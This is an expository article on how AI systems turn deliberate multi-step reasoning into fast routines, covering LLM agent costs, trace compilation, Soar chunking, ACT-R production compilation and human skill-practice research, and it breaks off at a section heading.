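# Turning Learned Multi-Step Procedures into Fast Routines, or Running Them Through a Large Model Each Time

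## What it means to turn reasoning into a routine

A system turns reasoning into a routine when it works out a task step by step and then stores a procedure for doing the task again without repeating the reasoning. People do this through practice. A learner driver attends to the clutch, the mirror and the gear lever one at a time, but a year later can change gear while holding a conversation. Psychologists call this automaticity. Software can do the same, which Wray, Kirk and Laird (2025) call knowledge compilation in *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents*. Their examples go back to STRIPS, a robot planner of the early 1970s that saved finished plans as single units for later use.

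Large language models have made the subject practical again, because people now give them everyday chores that recur with small changes, and by default the models reason through each one from scratch. Here, deliberate reasoning means working through a task and choosing each step as it comes. A routine is a stored procedure that carries out a familiar task without reasoning about each step again. Compiling means turning a procedure that a system first carried out by deliberate reasoning into a routine that is faster or cheaper to run.

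### One request, carried out twice

Suppose someone tells a phone assistant to move the wake-up alarm half an hour earlier and switch off the rest. An agent, which is a language model that acts in a loop, starts with the request and a list of apps it may use. It has no access to anything from last week's alarm request. It looks up the clock app's operations, reads their documentation and asks for the list of alarms. It gets back three: "Wake up" at 7:00, "Gym" at 7:30 and "Go to sleep" at 23:00. The model picks the 7:00 alarm, calculates the new time, 6:30, sends the change and reads the reply. If the reply is an error, it tries another way. Then it switches off the other two alarms and reports that it has finished.

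A stored program can do the same job with much less reasoning. It fetches the list, finds the alarm, subtracts thirty minutes, writes the new time, switches off the others and reports. It needs a model only to interpret the wording of the request. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) built such a program from records of an agent's successful runs. A model chooses from fixed options which kind of alarm the user means and whether it should ring earlier or later, and ordinary code does everything else. On simulated phones, the agent averaged 7.7 model calls and typically took 38 seconds, while the program made two calls and took 0.6 seconds.

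A plain script with no model in it may fail as soon as the user phrases the request differently or names another alarm. The agent is slower because it works through the whole procedure again each time, but it can handle these changes.

### Why every added step costs time and money

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for the company's Claude models, so the alarm request is about twenty tokens long. The model produces each token with a forward pass, which is a single run of its neural network from input to output. This run uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has fixed. The model then adds the new token to the text and runs again to produce the next one.

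Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which estimates how much text the world's chips could generate, describes the work involved in running a large model. The model can process all its input tokens in parallel, but it must generate output tokens one after another because each depends on those before it. Every token requires one multiplication and one addition for each weight the model activates, plus further work that grows with the length of the text so far. At each output step, the hardware must also move the weights out of memory. For Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, this means moving 500 gigabytes, which takes a rack of 72 Nvidia chips nearly a thousandth of a second even at its theoretical top speed. Operators can share this work across hundreds of users by serving them in the same pass, but that doesn't reduce the number of tokens each user has to wait for.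 A small "draft" model can partly reduce the delay by proposing several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in one pass.

Much of the text that a current model writes is a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer. This reasoning generally improves the result, but its tokens take time and compute to generate, like any others. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a test report on a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, shows the effect by running the same model at five levels of effort. At the lowest level, the model wrote 10.3 million tokens over the whole test suite and took 3.1 minutes per task. At the highest, it wrote 54.3 million and took 19.2 minutes. It wrote at nearly the same speed at both levels, 49 and 45 tokens per second, so nearly all the extra time went into extra tokens. The wait for the first word of an answer rose from 3 seconds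 to 200. The extra reasoning raised the model's score from 43 to 57, but the third level already reached 55 with fewer than half the tokens of the highest.

An agent adds a second kind of repetition. Wray and colleagues describe ReAct, an influential early design in which the model writes a thought, issues an action, receives the result and repeats. They estimate that this at least doubles the number of exchanges with the model. *AgentPRO* (2026) points out that each exchange can carry the same instructions and tool descriptions again, along with a growing history of results. If the instructions take up *s* tokens and each round adds *h* tokens of history, then *n* calls read *ns* + *hn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. With 2,000 tokens of instructions and 1,000 more per round, eight calls read 44,000 tokens and sixteen read 152,000, so doubling the number of calls more than triples the tokens read.

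Providers reduce the cost of rereading by keeping recently processed text in a cache and charging less for it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens of new input, $0.20 for input from the cache and $40 for output, so output costs 200 times as much as cached input. The programmer Simon Willison asked the previous version, Fable 5.1, for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle and received 1,998 tokens in 23.8 seconds for ten cents. Nobody would build a special tool to save ten cents once, but a firm that makes the same kind of request ten thousand times a day might build one.

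### Interpreters and compilers

The word "compiling" comes from programming, where there are two classic ways to run a program. An interpreter works out what each instruction means and carries it out before moving to the next. If a loop repeats one line a thousand times, a simple interpreter works out the meaning of that line a thousand times. A compiler translates the whole program into the processor's own instructions beforehand. The translation takes time, but it happens once, and the program can then run without the compiler. A compiled program usually runs much faster than an interpreted one but is harder to change on the spot.

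An agent resembles an interpreter for plain-language requests. *Compiled AI* (2026) describes the opposite arrangement, in which a model runs once to generate a program. Fixed code then controls every later transaction and calls a model only within narrowly specified tools.

A programming language has exact rules, so a correct compiler produces code that does what the source program specifies. Compiling an agent's behaviour is less exact because it usually starts from traces, the records of particular runs, and a trace does not show which of its details were essential. For example, the record of one morning's alarm request cannot show whether "half an hour" is part of the procedure or a value that will change next week. Whoever compiles the behaviour therefore has to guess what future requests will look like, and the guess can be wrong.

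A just-in-time compiler combines interpreting and compiling. It starts by interpreting a program, compiles the parts that run often, and goes back to interpreting if an assumption behind the compiled code turns out to be false. The system in *PreAct* (2026), which operates computer applications through their screens, works in much the same way. On a new task it runs the full agent and then stores a program. On later runs it replays that program, using checks called guards to confirm at each stage that the screen is in the expected state. If a guard fails, for example because an error message has appeared or a button is missing, the agent takes over. This is called fallback, and the path the agent finds can become a new branch of the stored program.

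### Where a routine can live

The most familiar form for a routine is program code. Examples include the alarm program and the crafting recipes that Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent, writes for itself in JavaScript. A person can read code before it runs and can test or forbid particular actions.

A routine can also be a small separate network. Engineers collect many examples of a large model's answers and train a smaller model to reproduce them, which is called distillation. Such a network might only read alarm requests and return the alarm and its new time. It handles varied wording better than a hand-written rule, but nobody can read its weights as they would read a program, and something else has to decide which requests to send to it.

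The remaining option is to store the routine in the general model itself. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, adjusts the model's weights until it gives the right answer without writing out the reasoning. The same network then serves as both routine and reasoner, so nothing has to choose between them. But the model also uses those weights for every other task, so the training can make it worse at some of them.

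Written notes are a borderline case. Many agents load skill files, which are plain-language instructions for a particular kind of task. A good skill file spares the agent a lot of exploring, but the model still reads the file and decides each step on every run, so it shortens deliberate reasoning without replacing it.

### Fewer steps or cheaper steps

The time a task takes is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. A routine can reduce either number, and which one it reduces depends largely on where the routine is stored.

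Code mostly reduces the computation each step takes. The alarm program still fetches the list, finds the alarm, computes the time and writes it. But a processor can subtract thirty minutes in a handful of instructions, while a language model needs billions of operations for each token it writes to do the same calculation. A trained network mostly takes fewer steps. If a model used to write three hundred tokens of reasoning before its answer and now answers at once, it avoids three hundred forward passes, and each remaining pass takes about as much computation as before. A small separate network can reduce both the number of passes and the computation in each one.

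The division is not strict. Agents spend many of their actions looking around, and a program written afterwards can leave those out. García-Carrasco and colleagues cite an earlier system, TraceCompiler, that cut a task in a payment app from 34 calls to 11. Their own alarm program also makes fewer model calls than the agent, which looks like a saving in steps if only model calls are counted, but the core operations on the phone are the same.

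Code that carries out every step more cheaply leaves intermediate results that a person or another program can check, such as the list of alarms, the alarm selected and the new time. A network that goes straight from request to answer produces no such results, and it has to do in a few passes what used to take hundreds, which may not be possible for every task. However, the money saved by making steps cheaper shrinks whenever the price of running a general model falls.

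### Reflexes, skills and cached answers

Only some fast responses made without reasoning are routines in the sense used here. A reflex, such as pulling a hand away from a hot stove, is not a routine because it is innate, and nobody has to work it out and then practise until it becomes quick. The counterpart in a machine is behaviour that a designer built in from the start, such as a thermostat switching on the heating.

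A practised skill begins as deliberate reasoning. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Booch, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how it becomes routine, using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms "system 1" for fast, intuitive thinking and "system 2" for slow, effortful thinking. In this account, system 2 solves a new problem with effort, and its solutions accumulate as examples that system 1 can eventually use with little effort. The paper's typical example is reading one's native language. It adds that complicated arithmetic never moves to system 1 for almost everyone, however often they do it.

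A cached answer is a stored result for one particular question. Most adults remember that seven times eight is 56 instead of calculating it. Remembering is faster than using a skill but much narrower, since knowing that answer doesn't help with seven times eighty-three. For the alarm, a cached answer would be the instruction to set alarm number one to 6:30. This works tomorrow if nothing has changed, but it does the wrong thing once the user has moved the alarm to eight o'clock. The stored program counts as a skill because it reads the current alarms and computes from them.

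A skill and a cached answer can look alike in practice. García-Carrasco and colleagues found that one of their early compiled programs contained its own copy of the musicians from the recorded runs. The program worked on that copy, its results matched it, and the compiler reported success. Running a program on a new case with different data shows whether it is a skill or a cached answer. The difference is still one of degree, because every routine works for some range of situations and fails beyond it.

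### The question in dispute

Researchers agree that a routine can beat deliberate reasoning on a task that repeats exactly, but they disagree about how much of a capable system's work routines should do and whether general intelligence requires them.

Some researchers hold that any general intelligence must automate its own reasoning. Wray and colleagues tentatively lean this way. They observe that the designers of quite different systems, including the cognitive architectures Soar and ACT-R, independently arrived at some form of knowledge compilation, and they take this convergence as a hint about what general intelligence needs. Others think a sufficiently capable model can work through the task each time, and that doing so lets it notice when a new case differs from earlier ones. Those who favour routines disagree about where to keep them. Some prefer code because it takes little compute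 to run and is easy to read, while others prefer trained weights because they tolerate messy input. A mixed position is to keep the general model available and use routines only where a check can confirm that they apply.

All of these positions depend on empirical conditions that Wray and colleagues describe. Compiling assumes that the system will meet similar situations again, and it is worthwhile only while storing routines and finding the right one take relatively few resources.

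## The argument that a general intelligence must automate its own reasoning

The convergence that Wray and colleagues take as a hint comes partly from Soar, a cognitive architecture that John Laird and others have developed since the early 1980s. A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes on which programmers build agents for many different tasks. Soar's designers hope that it will support general intelligence. In *Chunking in Soar*, Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985) call a general learning mechanism a necessary component of such a system, and they propose chunking as a hypothesis about what that mechanism could be. In chunking, Soar stores the outcome of its own reasoning as a new rule. Others have since made the stronger claim that any general intelligence must turn its reasoning into routines.

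### The premises

The case for this claim is spread over several works. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. An agent has limited time for each decision, because the world keeps changing while it thinks.
2. Deliberate reasoning costs more with every step, and hard problems take many steps.
3. Tasks recur, so an agent can use again what it has already worked out.
4. Hard tasks consist of easier ones, and an agent can manage the hard ones only if the easier ones are already cheap.

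The conclusion is that a general intelligence must convert its deliberate reasoning into routines.

The time an agent has to act depends on the task and is an empirical question. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, says that real-time behaviour requires each decision to take no more than about 50 milliseconds. That limit is reasonable for a robot moving among people, but an agent that sorts the previous day's mail overnight has hours to finish.

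Wray and colleagues point out that searching for a multi-step solution can be NP-complete, which means that the time every known method needs can grow very rapidly with the size of the problem. An agent with two options at each point and no idea which is better may have to examine about a thousand sequences to look ten steps ahead, and about a million to look twenty. How often an agent knows so little is an empirical question, because good judgement can rule out most options without examining them.

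Whether tasks recur is also an empirical question. Parts of tasks seem more likely to recur than whole tasks. For example, a driver may never make exactly the same journey twice but changes gear on every journey.

Laird gives the example of a robot that cleans a room, a task made of easier tasks. To fetch an object, the robot must remember its present location, find the object, go to it, pick it up and return. Picking it up breaks down further into movements of the arm and gripper. Soar can reason through all these levels, but if it had to do so every time, each small movement would be a new problem. Laird and colleagues describe bottom-up learning, in which Soar first makes rules for goals that need no subgoals and, once it has those, can start on the goals above them. They left open whether this works better than learning at every level from the start.

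If all four premises hold, converting reasoning into routines is useful. To show that it is necessary, the argument must also rule out an agent that reasons fast enough without routines, and an agent whose makers supply all the routines it needs. Laird and colleagues give a reason to doubt that makers could supply them all. They argue that learning must be able to improve every part of a system, because any part that cannot improve will come to dominate the total effort. Suppose practice makes nine-tenths of a task a hundred times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole task becomes only about nine times faster, and the unimproved tenth now takes more than 90 per cent of the time. Programmers who supplied the routines in advance would have to foresee each of these bottlenecks. Ruling out an agent that reasons fast enough without routines is harder, and depends on what conversion saves.

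### Earlier programs that stored solutions

Soar's designers built on earlier work, including the robot planner STRIPS, which stored finished plans as macro-operators. An operator is a single action the planner can choose, such as going through a door, and a macro-operator is a sequence of operators. With a macro-operator for getting a box from one room to the next, a planner can choose the whole sequence in one decision instead of searching for each step, although the robot still has to carry out the steps.

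Explanation-based learning, developed in the 1980s, works out which details of a recorded run mattered. The program uses stored facts about the domain to explain why the run succeeded, and keeps only the features that the explanation needs. Suppose a robot gets through a green door by pushing it. The explanation depends on the door being unlocked and opening outwards, but not on its colour, so the resulting rule applies to doors of any colour. One run can be enough if the program already has the facts about doors needed to explain it.

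### How Soar turns reasoning into a rule

Chunking also identifies the details that mattered, but it does so from the record of Soar's own reasoning. Soar stores its knowledge of how to act in production rules, which are if-then rules that apply whenever their conditions match the description of the current situation in working memory. All matching rules apply in parallel, proposing operators and adding preferences among them. A fixed procedure then uses these preferences to pick an operator. If they determine a choice, Soar acts at once.

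Laird and colleagues illustrate what happens otherwise with the Eight Puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide within a frame of nine cells. Suppose the empty cell is in the middle of the left-hand column and Soar needs to move it to the centre. The tile above, below or to the right could slide into the empty cell. If no rule prefers any of these moves, Soar has reached an impasse.

Soar responds to an impasse by creating a subgoal, in this case to choose between the three moves. It can use all its problem-solving abilities on the subgoal, and if it reaches another impasse, it creates a further subgoal. In the example, Soar has no rule for judging the moves, so it tries one on an internal copy of the board. Sliding the right-hand tile to the left puts the empty cell in the centre. Soar marks this move as a success, which gives it a reason to prefer the move and resolves the impasse. It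 then discards the intermediate work.

Soar also makes a new rule. In the current version, which Laird describes, Soar starts from the subgoal's result, finds the rule that produced it, and checks which items in working memory that rule matched. Items that existed before the subgoal become conditions of the new rule. If an item was created during the subgoal, Soar repeats the check on the rule that created it, until it has traced everything to the situation before the impasse. The subgoal's result becomes the new rule's action. Soar also replaces the labels of particular objects with variables, so that the rule can match other objects later.

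The rule Soar makes from the example marks a move as a success if it brings the empty cell to where it should be and every tile is either in place or does not matter yet. The rule leaves out the number on the sliding tile because Soar never needed to check it. The next time these conditions hold, the rule applies immediately, so Soar no longer has to simulate the move to judge it.

How widely a rule applies depends on how the system describes the world. An earlier program by Richard Korf stored the Eight Puzzle as a list of positions, one for each numbered tile, so it could not look up a position without also looking at the tile's number. If Soar had used that description, its rules would have mentioned particular tiles and missed many cases where they should have applied. Unproductive reasoning can also make a rule too narrow. In the 1985 runs, Soar collected everything its rules had matched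 during the subgoal, a cruder method than the current one, so details from a move that led nowhere could become conditions of the new rule.

A rule can also leave out too much. Soar could learn rules that replaced the current board with one on which the next tile was already in place. This works when Soar is only imagining moves, but on a real puzzle the tiles would not have moved. Laird and colleagues warn of "illusions about having done something that was not actually done". They avoided the problem by letting Soar learn only rules for choosing moves, so that it still had to make each one. Any system that compiles its own behaviour has to distinguish the thinking it can skip from the actions it must still carry out.

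Chunking in current Soar also requires that the decisions inside a subgoal come out the same way each time, so Soar does not use it where numerical estimates of value determine the choice. This restriction would be awkward for language models, which usually pick each token partly at random.

### Sixty-one rules for the Eight Puzzle

Laird and colleagues tested chunking on a method that Korf had devised for the Eight Puzzle. Korf's program used a table of 35 macro-operators, each a sequence of moves. To place the next tile, it looked up the sequence for that tile's current position and carried it out. The sequence might disturb tiles already in place, but it always put them back. The table let the program solve the puzzle from any solvable starting position without searching.

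Soar needed no table and no special program for learning one. It learned separate rules, each of which picked the right move at one point in a sequence, and together they had the same effect as Korf's 35 sequences. The number of rules required depended on how much one sequence could share with another:

| What the rules can share | Rules needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 230 |
| Nothing, but Soar never undoes its last move | 170 |
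| Identical endings of sequences for the same tile | 112 |
| Also rotated or mirrored patterns for the same tile | 83 |
| Also matching patterns for different tiles | 61 |

The last figure comes from actual runs, and the team worked out the others by hand. All the figures include only the rules for choosing between moves and would double if they also included the rules for judging moves.

The sharing is good evidence that what a system learns on one part of a task can reduce the work needed on other parts, as the argument requires. Soar learned all 61 rules in three trials, which the researchers had selected carefully. For the full set, a person told it at each choice which move to try first, and Soar then confirmed that the move worked. Without this guidance, it searched too slowly to find eight of the sequences, which required looking at least eight moves ahead. So chunking saved Soar from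 solving a problem a second time, but Soar still had to solve it once, and it needed help with the hardest sequences.

### How ACT-R merges two rules

Like Soar, ACT-R turns deliberate steps into production rules. The psychologist John Anderson developed this cognitive architecture to model human thought. The review *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) cautions against treating the two systems as the same just because both are built on such rules. Soar's learning depends on impasses and subgoals, while ACT-R has no equivalent of these and learns when two rules act one after the other.

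It keeps facts separately from skills, and a rule can request only one fact from memory at a time. Waiting for facts is slow. Taatgen and Lee (2003), in *Production Compilation*, describe how ACT-R avoids some of the waiting, using a simulated air traffic control game. A model of a player starts with two rules that would suit almost any task:

- If you have to decide on an action, look in memory for a successful experience in a similar situation.
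- If you have found such an experience, do what you did then.

Suppose the player has to land a DC-10 airliner. The first of these rules requests a memory, and what comes back is that a DC-10 once landed safely on the short runway. The other rule then copies that decision. Production compilation merges the two rules and writes the remembered fact into the result:

- If you have to land a DC-10, land it on the short runway.

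The new rule acts once instead of twice and does not have to wait for memory. *Proceduralization in ACT-R* calls this the most basic speed-up possible. But in the game, a DC-10 may use the short runway only in some weather and runway conditions, so the new rule will sometimes be wrong. Taatgen and Lee blame the strategy of copying old decisions and say that the merging itself is sound. That is fair, but it also means that compiling preserves the faults in the original reasoning and speeds up the decisions that result from them.

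Production compilation produces much narrower rules than chunking does. Suppose three rules add three numbers by looking up the sum of two of them and then adding the third. According to Taatgen and Lee, Soar or an older version of ACT-R could combine these into one rule that adds any three numbers in a single step, which people cannot do even after long practice. Production compilation always puts the retrieved facts into the new rule. After practice with 1, 2 and 3, it produces the rule "if the goal is to add 1, 2 and 3, the answer is 6", which does not apply to 9, 3 and 4. Such a rule is close to a cached answer and is useful only for sums that come up often. Taatgen and Lee therefore say that people learn rules only for frequent situations, so in their account how often a task recurs determines whether a person can automate it.

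The older version of ACT-R had a broader mechanism, knowledge compilation, which could merge longer series of steps and then generalise the result. Anderson gave it up because there was little evidence for it in human behaviour and because it learned faulty rules, some of which sent the model into endless loops. Taatgen and Lee add that chunking sometimes produced rules that were too general, and that both systems tended to build ever larger rules that took too long to match.

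This history weakens the hint that Wray and colleagues take from Soar and ACT-R both arriving at some form of compiling, because the two systems were not very independent. Chunking began as a psychological theory of memory and practice, Laird says that the human mind inspired Soar's structure, and ACT-R is a model of human thought. Their agreement is good evidence about what helps a mind organised like ours, but weaker evidence about every possible general intelligence. The two systems also still differ in how much they compile.

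### Adding programs to intuition

An artificial mind might automate its thinking in ways that people can't. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) lists advantages that other minds could have over human ones, including the blending of deliberate and automatic processes. Such a mind might use deliberate thought in tasks that people do automatically, such as forming a new concept. It might also write a new program and make it part of its own thinking. Yudkowsky compares this to the chess champion Garry Kasparov being able to connect his brain to a computer and write search trees that feed into his intuitive view of the board.

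A strong player sees many threats at a glance, thanks to years of practice, but has to work out long sequences of moves deliberately. In Yudkowsky's example, the program would work out the sequences, and its findings would be part of what the player saw. Soar's chunking can store only the results of reasoning it has already done, whereas a program can search positions its author has never considered. The mind would need to understand chess search well enough to write the program, but it would not need to practise.

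Laird and colleagues considered deliberate learners, systems that treat their own improvement as a problem to solve and design changes to themselves. They chose a simpler mechanism for Soar, partly because it requires no reasoning beyond the task at hand. Language-model agents that write code for their own later use are closer to deliberate learners.

Yudkowsky describes this ability as something a sufficiently intelligent AI might have, so he treats it as a possible result of intelligence, not a requirement for it. In the same work he argues against looking for a single essence of intelligence, so he offers weak support for the view that automating one's reasoning is that essence. His example does show that an artificial mind's routines need not resemble habits and could instead be exact programs that the mind can inspect and rewrite.

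### The gap in language-model agents

Early agents built on language models had very little of this machinery. Wray and colleagues compared them with older architectures and identified two recurring designs that the mainstream had not yet adopted. One was reconsideration, in which an agent checks from time to time whether its goal or plan still makes sense, and the other was knowledge compilation.

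Wray and colleagues found partial examples. Besides Voyager, which stores Minecraft recipes as code, they mention a system that used a language model's reasoning to write production rules for Soar. Another agent, Reflexion, writes comments on its own failures and stores them for its next attempt at the same task, but the comments help little or not at all with other tasks. ExpeL comes closest in their view. It draws general lessons in plain language from its early attempts at problems and uses them later. But it draws these lessons in a separate training stage, while Soar and ACT-R learn as they perform their ordinary tasks. Wray and colleagues found no agent that reasons through a task once and automatically forms a shortcut for the next time. They also predicted that such agents would run into the utility problem, in which finding and testing stored routines takes more computation than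 the routines save.

Laird's group has not yet published an agent of this kind. The *45th Soar Workshop* (2025) lists a fifteen-minute talk by Robert Wray on bringing Soar's task decomposition and knowledge compilation to language-model agents. The group's later papers in Soar's *Publications*, which runs into 2026, are about how agents can monitor their own thinking, respond to unfamiliar events and deal with conflicting constraints, and no title mentions a compiler for language-model agents. *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration*, an earlier paper by Laird, Wray and colleagues, considered adding a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to an architecture such as Soar and training it continually on the agent's own experience.

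*Cognitive Agent Compilation for Explicit Problem Solver Modeling* (2026) borrows from this tradition. It uses a language model as teacher to a much simpler agent, whose knowledge is stored as separate entries. Each entry states its goal and the conditions under which it applies, much like a production rule. When the agent fails at a problem, the teacher reads the record of the attempt and adds entries. The large model's reasoning becomes explicit knowledge for the smaller system, but the teacher itself learns nothing from this and would need just as much reasoning the next time.

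### Necessity by definition

The boldest statement of the argument is in *AUTO* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026), which presents a system that turns records of an agent's behaviour into small programs and trained models. The paper calls this system "the AGI compiler", a title it describes as "a claim of necessity, not of achievement". It argues that any general intelligence must be able to turn its experience into lasting skill, but does not claim to have built one. It cites Soar and explanation-based learning as forerunners. In the paper's view, a system that repeats the full computation every time it makes the same decision has no lasting competence of its own.

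This argument differs from the one about limited time because Jaber and Jaber make turning experience into skill part of what general intelligence means. A system that never does this therefore isn't generally intelligent, however fast it is. Whether to accept that conclusion depends largely on how one defines the term. A model might be able to do any intellectual task a person can do, even though its weights never change and it keeps no notes. It would have general intelligence if the term means the range of tasks a system can handle, but not if it means the ability to improve through experience.

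A defender of the definition could reply that human tasks include learning a job over several months, which the imagined model could not do. This is a good point, but it shows only that a general intelligence needs memory. An agent learning a job has to keep what it finds out, such as which customers pay late, but it could keep this as notes and still reason through every decision. Showing that it also needs routines would take a further argument about speed or cost.

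### A reasoner fast enough to do without

The strongest reply to the argument about time is that it reflects the limits of human brains. Yudkowsky describes human neurons as working at about 200 cycles per second, and people may need to automate their skills because they reason so slowly. Deliberate reasoning is fast enough whenever all its steps fit in the time available. A routine helps by reducing the number of steps or the time each one takes, but a faster computer also shortens each step, and it does so for new tasks as much as for familiar ones.

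Laird's figures give this reply some support. He says that the kind of reasoning Soar does in subgoals takes humans more than a second, and that Soar can run hundreds to thousands of times faster than human time scales. At a hundred times human speed, two seconds of thought would take 20 milliseconds, well under the 50 milliseconds he allows for a real-time decision. Laird reports that the benefits of chunking far outweigh its drawbacks, and he does not conclude that Soar could do without it. But his finding shows only that chunking is useful, not that it is necessary.

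Yudkowsky suggests that a mind might also avoid routines by doing simple, uncreative deliberate thinking in a faster, stripped-down form. It would still choose each step as it came, so it could notice that something had changed, but each step would take less computation. Running a smaller language model on the easy parts of a task is a rough present-day equivalent.

One answer is that extra speed helps little with blind search. With two options at each point, a computer a thousand times faster can look only about ten steps further ahead in the same time, whereas a stored solution removes the search. This holds for problems like the Eight Puzzle, where Soar failed for this reason. It applies less to a reasoner with good judgement, which considers only one or two promising options. If the number of steps grows only in proportion to the length of the task, a thousandfold gain in speed allows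 tasks a thousand times as long.

Tasks made of other tasks are harder for the fast reasoner. Suppose a task has five parts, each of those has five parts, and so on through four layers, ending in 625 basic actions. An agent that takes twenty steps of reasoning to decide on each action needs 12,500 steps. An agent with routines for everything below the top layer reasons only about the five main parts, which takes 100 steps. To keep up, an agent without routines would have to reason 125 times faster, and each further layer would multiply that by five. Because the speed required depends on the number of layers, no single speed is enough for every task.

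Even the fast reasoner relies on routines. It has to take some steps without reasoning about how to take them, or it would never finish. In Soar these steps are rule matches, and in a language model they are forward passes. A forward pass can recognise a word, recall a fact or complete a familiar line of code because the model acquired those abilities in training. Capable language models therefore show that a system can work on a very wide range of tasks with a large stock of automatic abilities acquired beforehand, without adding to them as it goes. They do not show that a mind can work by deliberate reasoning alone. The argument for necessity would have to rule out a system that works with such a fixed stock of abilities, and its four premises do not.

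A system without new routines will struggle when it has to act in real time. In Jaber and Jaber's tests, one call to a small OpenAI model to decide where a support ticket should go took 904 milliseconds. That is about eighteen times what Laird allows for a real-time decision, so a robot that depended on such calls would be too slow even if each decision took only one. A one-second delay hardly matters for support tickets, where the reason to use a routine is to save money. Each decision cost 55.6 millionths of a dollar, or about 56 dollars for a million tickets. A company might well want to save that money, but a system without the routine would be no less intelligent.

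## What human practice shows about automatic skill

The designers of Soar and ACT-R drew on human practice when they designed ways for a machine to turn reasoning into rules. People who want machines to build routines still compare those routines to muscle memory. Psychologists have measured practice for more than a century, and their experiments show when a skill becomes automatic and what a person loses by automating it.

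In 1964 the psychologist Paul Fitts divided skill learning into three stages. In the cognitive stage, learners work from instructions and often recite them as they go. In the associative stage, they find and correct their errors and stop reciting. In the autonomous stage, they keep getting faster, often for as long as they practise.

*Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, 1981) describes a student in the early stages of learning geometry. The student's textbook had just introduced the rule that two triangles are congruent, meaning identical in size and shape, if two sides and the angle between them match. On the first problem that needed this rule, the student reread it several times and fitted it to the diagram one part at a time, pausing often. After four more problems, the student recognised that the rule applied "right off the top of my head", without reciting it or checking each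 part aloud.

### Practice on a task that stays the same

*Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977) distinguished two ways of carrying out a mental task. Controlled processing is slow, takes attention and usually deals with one item at a time, but a person can change it at will. Automatic processing is fast and can deal with several items at once, but it takes a lot of training and is hard to suppress.

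Four people practised searching for letters. On each trial, a person memorised four consonants, then looked for any of them in twenty brief displays of two letters each. For two people, the targets always came from the first half of the alphabet and the distractors (the other letters) from the second half. For the other two, it was the reverse. For each person, therefore, a target letter was never a distractor.

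When each display lasted 200 milliseconds, people found just over half of the targets at first and about 90 per cent after 1,500 trials. They said they had silently rehearsed the four letters for roughly the first 600 trials and later only glanced at them. The experimenters then cut the display time to 120 milliseconds, and after 600 more trials people found about 82 per cent. Shiffrin and Schneider estimated that controlled search would have needed 600 to 800 milliseconds per display to do as well.

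Shiffrin and Schneider then swapped the two sets of letters and told everyone about the change. People now found fewer targets than they had as complete beginners. They needed about 2,100 trials before they could find 90 per cent of the targets, compared with about 900 the first time. The researchers argued that the old targets still drew people's attention, which slowed the search for the new ones.

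The effect was stronger in four people who already had about 20,000 trials of practice. Two had always looked for consonants among digits, and the other two had looked for digits among consonants. When two targets appeared, they noticed both about 80 per cent of the time before the swap and about 20 per cent after it. All four had predicted that the swap would make no difference. Even after 30 further blocks of practice, their automatic detection had not appreciably returned.

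The same people did a version in which a character could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next. In this version, changing from digits to consonants, or the other way round, had almost no effect. By then every target and distractor had been a target in the consistent version, so all of them drew attention automatically. Shiffrin and Schneider's explanation is that these pulls on attention cancelled out. In another experiment, four new people practised for 24 sessions of about an hour each with letters that kept changing roles. They improved at first, but levelled off and were still using controlled search at the end. Practice makes a search automatic only if the same items consistently require the same response.

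Automatic skill may not always take thousands of trials to develop. In *Automatic/Controlled Processing Concepts and Their Implications for the Training of Skills*, a review of this research for people who design training, Schneider concludes that automatic processes can develop in few trials and that performance improves with the number of consistent, correct repetitions.

### The shape of the practice curve

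Practice saves a lot of time at first and then less and less. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, who later helped to develop Soar, reviewed results from many tasks and argued that they all followed one curve, the power law of practice:

*T* = *a* + *b*/*N*^*c*

Here *T* is the time a task takes on the *N*th attempt, *a* is the shortest time practice can reach, *b* is the amount of time practice could save, and *c* determines how quickly practice reduces the time.

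In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, Logan (1988) had people check equations such as A + 2 = C, which is true because C comes two letters after A. Each person practised 80 equations, using ten letters and the numbers 2 to 5, and saw each equation 72 times over twelve sessions. For true equations that added 2, the best-fitting curve for response time was *T* = 384 + 2,052/*N*^0.317, in milliseconds, where *N* is the attempt number. It gives 2,436 milliseconds for the first attempt, 1,373 for the tenth, 1,178 for the twentieth and 913 for the 72nd. The time therefore falls by more than a second over the first ten attempts, but by only a fifth of a second over the next ten.

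The power law was so widely accepted that Logan thought psychologists could reject any theory of skill that failed to predict it. But most of the evidence came from averages over many people. In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort fitted curves to thousands of separate practice records and found that an exponential curve described individual learners better than a power curve. On an exponential curve, each attempt removes the same fraction of the time that practice can still save, whereas on a power curve that fraction shrinks with practice.

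Averaging exponential learning curves can produce something that looks like a power curve. Suppose two learners each have one second to save. The quick learner removes 20 per cent of what remains on every attempt, and the slow learner removes 2 per cent. Their average remaining time falls by 54 per cent over the first ten attempts, 27 per cent over the next ten and about 20 per cent over the ten after that. The average improves at a falling rate even though neither learner's rate changes, because the quick learner soon has little left to save and the average then mostly reflects the slow one.

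Later work has modified the exponential law too. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, found that most of the kinds of task they examined fitted a delayed exponential, in which people improve slowly before the exponential speed-up begins.

After about 24 attempts at the equations that added 5, people in Logan's experiment suddenly began to improve faster, a change that no smooth curve predicts. Several said they had deliberately memorised these equations because they were the hardest. Gordon Logan also tried the task, and remembered G + 5 = L from his initials. Some of what looks like gradual automation is therefore a person deciding to use a different method.

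### Compiled rules or remembered answers

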